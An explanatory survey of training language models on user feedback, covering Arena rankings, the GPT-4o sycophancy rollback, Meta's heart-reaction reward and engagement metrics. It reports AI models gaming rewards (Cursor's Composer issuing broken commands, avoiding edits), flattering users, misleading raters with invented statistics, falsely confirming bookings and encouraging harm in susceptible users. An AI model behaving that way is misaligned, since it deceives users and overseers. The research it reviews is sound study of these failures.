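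For each complaint, the model being trained reads the whole conversation and is instructed to write a better answer. The new answer becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair, and the original the rejected one. After two rounds on the full data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench and from 37.7% to 46.6% on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. After correcting for length, the AlpacaEval 2 gain was only three points, from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers.

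A rival method that used the answers users liked as the chosen ones cut the same Qwen model's WildBench score to 37.9. But those answers came from older versions of ChatGPT, and training a newer model to prefer them may do harm even if users liked them. DRIFT's success is also hard to interpret, because every rejected answer came from ChatGPT and every chosen one from Qwen. The model could have improved simply by moving away from ChatGPT's habits. Replacing the rejected answers with ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about would show how much the complaints contribute.

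### Learning by hindsight

A method from March 2026 needs neither satisfaction labels nor preference pairs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that models are often able to fix an answer once they have read the user's objection. So they compare how likely the model was to write each token of its answer before and after reading the follow-up. With $x$ for the conversation so far, $o$ for the follow-up and $y_i$ for a token, the training signal is

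$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. If the comma after YES had a probability of 0.5 originally and 0.05 with the objection in the model's context, its signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3, and training makes it less likely. If the probability of YES rose from 0.6 to 0.9, its signal is +0.4, and training reinforces it. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalised both YES and the comma.

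The team trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models, both versions of Olmo, changed little on most tests.

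The method cannot learn from people who leave without replying, and about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the original set had no second message from the user. It also depends on how the model responds to objections. If the model tends to give in when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, training will make it less likely to give the correct answer in the first place.

A user's follow-ups can also be used to adapt a model's answers to that user alone. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the changes in a model's internal activity between its first answers to a user and its answers after that user's feedback. It then adds this average to the model's activity when the user asks something new, without retraining the model. In a test with 40 simulated users and an AI judge, the best setting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rating by 241 Elo points, equivalent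 to winning about 80% of comparisons with the unadjusted model. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones.

### When learning from users decays

Those experiments trained a model once or for a few rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night for up to a year. By day, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted in words. At night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp scored it from 0 to 100 on purchases it had never practised.

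The score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed near 62 when the judge had access to the true outcome. When the model instead judged its own work with access to the customer's comments, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and had fallen to 5 by the end of the year.

Kongsilp also tried using a separate small model, which stayed fixed, to interpret the customer's reactions. One version mistook customers politely giving up for success. In a typical case, the customer received nothing, thanked the main model warmly for trying, and left. Three of five runs learned from one to three such failures on the first night, and their scores collapsed to between 0 and 3 because the main model had more or less stopped buying anything. An improved version of the small model first checked whether the message gave a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and surrenders as success,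 down from 15.8%, and four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks.

But by day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. At least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes, but there were only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the judge that knew the outcome. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause for the decline.

In a second test, on customer service, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the model had done what they asked. Their gratitude was sincere and the reader understood it correctly, but 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. In a month, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's task completion rate fell from 23% to 4%. Bad labels explain only part of the drop. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, apparently because most of the successes came from one kind of task.

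The customers were all simulated and the models were tiny, so the speed of these collapses may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Customers' thanks are probably a misleading signal there too, because people often thank a chatbot before they can check its work.

### Training on accepted code

Programmers can often tell within seconds whether a code suggestion is good. Cursor, a code editor, tries to predict a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains its model on those reactions. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Because bad suggestions break programmers' concentration, it also has to learn when to show nothing.

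In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.35, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The threshold is a product decision. A company that wanted suggestions only above 40% would set the reward to 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for suggestion length, among other things. Without an adjustment like this, a model could earn a high reward by offering only short, obvious completions.

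The training method requires reactions to the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer bad ones. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made.

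Someone still has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for another editor. That system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The training data therefore treats a long suggestion as rejected if a programmer spends 12 seconds checking it, and as approved if the programmer accepts it but deletes it a minute later.

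Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, its model for larger coding jobs, where it also looks at what happens after the first click. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer also learned to score well without helping. The company had been discarding examples with broken commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. The team fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

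Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people who want their work done will object. This holds for failures that users can see and that the product records. In both of these cases, engineers had to find the gap in what the reward measured.

### How votes become rankings

Chatbot Arena, the source of the LMSYS conversations, began as a research project at UC Berkeley and opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, to Arena on 28 January 2026.

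Ranking models by their raw win rates would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, with one score for each model where a reward model has one for each answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out what this requires. The results must be a fair sample, every model must connect to every other through some chain of opponents, and a model that beats B, which beats C, should also beat C. On the site's scale, which resembles the one in chess, the chance that A beats B is

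$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

Anyone can volunteer to vote on Arena, and many voters come to try out models. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when it took its new name, and later counted over 10 million, with more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some conversations may not have offered a choice. Liu and colleagues found that LMSYS chats were shorter than WildChat's and contained more edge cases and badly defined tasks. A model that does well on such chats may be less impressive at work. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious of the rankings for this reason, after a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked well above the rest, while Claude 3.5,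 one of his favourites for daily use, ranked much lower.

Voters may also reward how an answer looks. LMArena says its work on "style and sentiment control" tries to separate qualities such as tone and formatting from helpfulness. The usual approach adds measured style differences to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that part of a win can be attributed to style. Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, a gap of 0.58 on the formula's scale, and A's answers are longer. If the extra length is worth an estimated 0.40, based on all the votes, A keeps a lead of 0.18 and would win about 54% of votes at equal length. The correction can go too far when the extra length was useful, and it can't account for traits that nobody has measured.

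### The Leaderboard Illusion

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the site. Users who tried the model were puzzled because they didn't find it that good. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites a likely explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it gave the public.

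Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and ten from Google between January and March. Companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. The abstract of the paper's final version replaces Meta's name with "one provider". Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site.

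Picking the best of many scores gives an inflated result even when the model versions are equally good. To show this, the team entered the same model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish can still benefit from that noise by publishing the higher one.

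The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 points or more. Arena objected that these gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. A rough calculation suggests a figure in between when votes are few. If 27 equally good versions each have a margin of error of 21 points, luck alone will make the best score about 21 points too high on average.

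Fresh votes remove that kind of error, but not real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues entered two distinct versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena considers it good that testing helps companies find the version people like best. That depends on whether the voters' taste is a good guide to quality, which the Maverick episode gives some reason to doubt.

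Singh and colleagues also objected to who receives the data. Every vote involves a user's request, which the companies behind the two models can keep if they run the models themselves. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Some models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while one small company's models never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8% as the audit reported. The figures differ mostly because the audit counted only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights are public brings its figure to 38.6%.

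To test how much the data helps, the team trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't directly measure how people would vote. It is still decent evidence that a model can get better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without getting much better at other tasks.

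Arena denied having a secret policy, saying that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. But it promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, and to mark the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost disappeared from voting, compared with 47 on the official list. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. Arena rejected the main demand, that companies must publish every score.

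### The rankings in late 2026

Arena now sells its services to some of the companies it ranks. It launched a paid evaluation product for AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and within eight months it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. This gives the company a reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't show that payment affects the rankings.

In *AI大模型周榜*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the ranking for the week of 16 to 22 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, followed by its Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth, so even the 11-point advantage that Arena concedes could move a model several places. The site says that the scores reflect users' preferences, not an absolute measure of ability, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. Kimi K3, from the Chinese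 company Moonshot, ranked 22nd, 39 points behind the leader. By the formula above, voters would pick Gemini 4 Carbon over Kimi K3 about 56% of the time.

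## What models learn from approval

Arena's voters, ChatGPT's users and most paid raters judge an answer soon after reading it, so they can reward only what they notice and like at the time. They often like an answer because it is correct and useful, but approval can also rise when the answer's quality stays the same or falls. People may enjoy hearing that they are right when they are wrong, or they may overlook a mistake. In conversation, a model can also change what a person believes or decides to do, and some of those changes increase approval without benefiting the person.

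### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose the applicant with the cover letter writes, "I think it covers everything they asked for," but the letter still leaves out the payroll experience. Before RLHF, the model agrees in 20% of its answers and points out the omission in the other 80%. Raters who see one answer of each kind pick the agreeable one 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score 0.41 higher than the other.

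With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training changes the model more. If all answers of one kind have the same score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. The model then agrees 27% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 65% when it is 0.2 and 94% when it is 0.1. The direction of the change depends on the labels. If raters had picked the critical answer 60% of the time, a $\beta$ of 0.2 would have cut agreement to 3%.

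Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general rule. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and they study the narrower case of endorsing a user's false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

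where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. Agreement increases if agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest scores.

Light training favors whichever kind of answer has the higher average score, but under heavy training a few very high-scoring answers can decide the result. Suppose every critical answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeable answers score −0.2 and the other 5% score 3. The agreeable answers average −0.04, so light training ($\beta = 10$) makes the model agree very slightly less often than before. Heavy training ($\beta = 1$) raises agreement from 20% to 31%. A developer who tried only the lighter setting would have no warning of this increase.

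The team tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess or "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score.

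The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Training against one of these reward models could therefore correct most false beliefs while reinforcing a large minority of them.

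### Whether raters prefer agreement

The idea that raters cause sycophancy rests partly on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five AI assistants. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

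To find out whether raters had rewarded sycophancy, the team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the strongest effects, but raters also favoured truthful answers. When the team used Claude 2's reward model to select high-scoring answers or train a model to produce them, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

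Agreeing with the user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user. The gap is the first column minus the third, in percentage points.

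| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when a factual claim is right | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters have a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it comes from cases where the user is right. This is evidence against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly where it does harm, when a user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. A model trained on Arena votes would probably differ from one trained on Community Alignment.

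One explanation is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also picks the better reply, because that person is likely to believe any mistakes in it. But Anthropic's crowd workers also judged their own conversations, and they showed only a small preference for agreement on the same kind of claim. They were playing the part of a user, which may matter, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

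A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect after training, as the cover-letter example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that sycophancy can also arise without human labels. They trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that de-emphasized those values. The team had picked values likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

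### Advice that people rate highly

People have more at stake when the question is about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o that endorsed their actions, and half to one that disapproved.

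Those who heard endorsement rated the answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher. They were also about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from real Reddit posts, read a reply and wrote to the other person involved. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how right people felt.

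A company that chose between these two chatbots by user ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to make amends. However, the study compared two extremes. The researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People may dislike condemnation without disliking tactful criticism, and condemnation may account for some of the extra willingness to apologize. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

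The endorsing chatbot was no more agreeable than products on the market. Between March and August 2025, the team tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already released and withdrawn a model that took this behaviour much further. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

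The GPT-4o update did well in most pre-launch checks. It scored well on OpenAI's test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

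OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

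OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and so produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second account, on 2 May, was more cautious. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. It said these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably added to the shift.

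For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the main reward's share falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. The other suspected causes are also plausible. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, and later work supports this. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points.

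OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and usage. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts the same clicks, which would explain the favourable A/B result. The testers' doubts were the only independent evidence, and OpenAI gave them less weight than the A/B result.

OpenAI said it would now test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as grounds to stop a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even minor updates. It has continued to work on the problem, and reducing sycophancy was one of the aims of Project Lily in 2026.

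### Training on "love" reactions

Meta ran a more informative experiment, because it varied the weight on approval and held the other weights fixed. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share to one in ten in their million training examples. The reward model scored a message that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score also tracked changes in the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

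The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both trained on the judgments of hired raters. The versions differed in the weight they gave to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in a safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
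|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The messages became more cheerful but not longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, because users tend to add a heart as they leave a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model had learned what correlates with hearts, which isn't always what causes users to give them. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case it answered every line of a user's gibberish with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

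The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The other 998,720 messages got no heart, and the A/B test didn't measure how those users felt. Han and colleagues write that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both got somewhat worse in their own figures. They report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 suggests that hired raters would prefer the original model's answers about 56% of the time.

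The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. The team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### Errors that raters miss

A rater who wants the truth can still approve a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this more likely. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The team trained it using either a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The team rewarded it when a program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

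The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. Training the model made people approve more of its answers but barely made the answers more correct. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Increase in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
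|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and some used made-up statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't putting in less effort.

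A later check of the code casts doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model for the reading task never received the passage, so it could only score how convincing an answer sounded. The model being trained received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. In their rerun of the original training, that model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

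They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. Training against an Arena-based reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up as well as on the missing text. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, since people in an earlier study had also judged without the whole story. The original paper doesn't mention this.

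Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. The people in the original study had the passage in front of them, yet more of them accepted wrong answers after the model was trained. The original study is therefore still evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts produces answers that also fool hurried people who could check them, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does the same. The rerun suggests that approval can teach a model to answer correctly if the judge has the information needed to check the answers.

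### Influencing the person who gives the feedback

If a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error, the user sees only what the chatbot writes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes this among four situations in which a small Llama model learned from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

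Because the simulated users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other conversations, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to play down the dangers of harmful choices users were considering. The starting model had gone through safety training and rarely did most of these things, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

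The most troubling result came from therapy-style conversations. Most of the simulated users rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do things like take drugs. Even when that second group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage such behavior, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A model can learn to give harmful encouragement to the users who approve of it, even if they are a small share of all users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 98% of users approve of good advice 60% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. For the other 2%, the rates are 20% and 90%. Giving everyone good advice gets 59.2% approval overall, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. A model that gives each group the response it prefers gets 60.6%, a gain of only 1.4 points over good advice for everyone, which an A/B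 test could easily miss. But in conversations with the susceptible group, encouragement gets 70 points more approval than good advice, so training pushes the model strongly towards it there.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change, and after training with only 2% susceptible users, the scores were no different from the starting model's. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour in therapy conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from claiming false success in the booking task, but the model talked users out of booking instead, which is harder for a filter to catch.

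All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They also instructed some simulated users to reward harmful replies. So the experiments show what a model can learn if such users exist and it can recognize them, but not how common such users are. Carroll, who also worked on the critique of Wen's study, considers feedback from users riskier than feedback from paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it. Live chats between raters and models are an exception.

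### Whether other rewards can keep approval in check

Developers still have reasons to use approval. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also know things that hired raters have to guess, such as whether a reply suited their mood. Defenders usually argue that approval is safe as one reward among several, provided the others measure accuracy and safety.

Meta's experiment gives this some support. With a weight of 0.1, the model got about 10% more hearts and became slightly less helpful, and the team saw no repeated farewells. But messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled, and unsafe answers rose as much as they did at the higher weight. Developers also have to choose the weights and check them again after every change. At OpenAI, a set of changes that had each looked beneficial weakened the main reward's influence.

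What a model learns also depends on how the rewards are combined. In Meta's training, each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so a needless farewell could earn a high score for hearts without being scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that also score well for helpfulness. A friendly goodbye would then still be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one.

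Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the cover-letter example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They haven't tested it in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method also requires a program that can recognize both the false belief and the endorsement, and a model under heavy training may learn wordings that the program misses.

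Balancing one source of feedback with another works best against users' preference for agreement, because another judge can see that the user is wrong. It helps much less with errors that nobody notices, since a second group of hurried raters will miss the same mistakes. In the booking task, the missing information was in the system's record, which the developer can read and the user can't. A reward based on that record would penalize a false confirmation, but not a chatbot that talked the user out of the trip.

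## What models learn from engagement

Engagement is how often, how long or how intensively people use a product. One reason to train on it is that what people do over the days after a conversation can expose failures that approval misses. A user who believes a chatbot's false booking confirmation may give it a thumbs-up, but will probably stop trusting the chatbot after finding that there is no seat on the plane. Persuasive replies can't hide such failures as easily once people see the results. Engagement data is also cheap to collect and plentiful, because a product records it for every user, including the great majority who never click a feedback button.

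Engagement can be a misleading signal because people often spend more time on something than they think it deserves. They may also spend longer with a chatbot because it is slow to help.

### When longer use means less benefit

Suppose one chatbot fixes a user's spreadsheet in 4 turns, for a benefit of 10. Another takes 12 turns and leaves part of the problem unsolved, for a benefit of 6. A developer who treats more turns as better will pick the second chatbot. If each turn takes time the user values at 0.25, the net benefit is 10 − 1 = 9 for the first chatbot and 6 − 3 = 3 for the second.

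Counting turns over a longer period may correct the mistake. If people return to the first chatbot four times a month and to the second only once, the first gets 16 turns a month and the second gets 12. But a user who needs help with only one broken spreadsheet a month still produces three times as many turns with the worse chatbot.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies what happens when users act on impulse as well as on judgment. It compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in both cases. An empty salad bowl would be a better reason to refill, because people are less likely to eat salad on impulse.

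In their model, a user works through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has an average value of $\bar{v}$, and $W$ is what the user could have gained by doing something else. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that the user still has something to gain from the next one. Once there is nothing left to gain, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability $p$ of tempting them on to another. The expected number of items per visit, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are

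$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second term in each formula covers the items that the user consumes on impulse. They make the visit longer and reduce its benefit. If $\bar{v}$ is 3, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, the user wants five items on average:

| Probability of being tempted on ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
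| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

In this model, as a company makes its content steadily more tempting, a user's visits nearly triple in length, and then the user quits. Visits are longest just before that point, at 15 items, when the user gains nothing from them. The company sincerely wants to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they consume.

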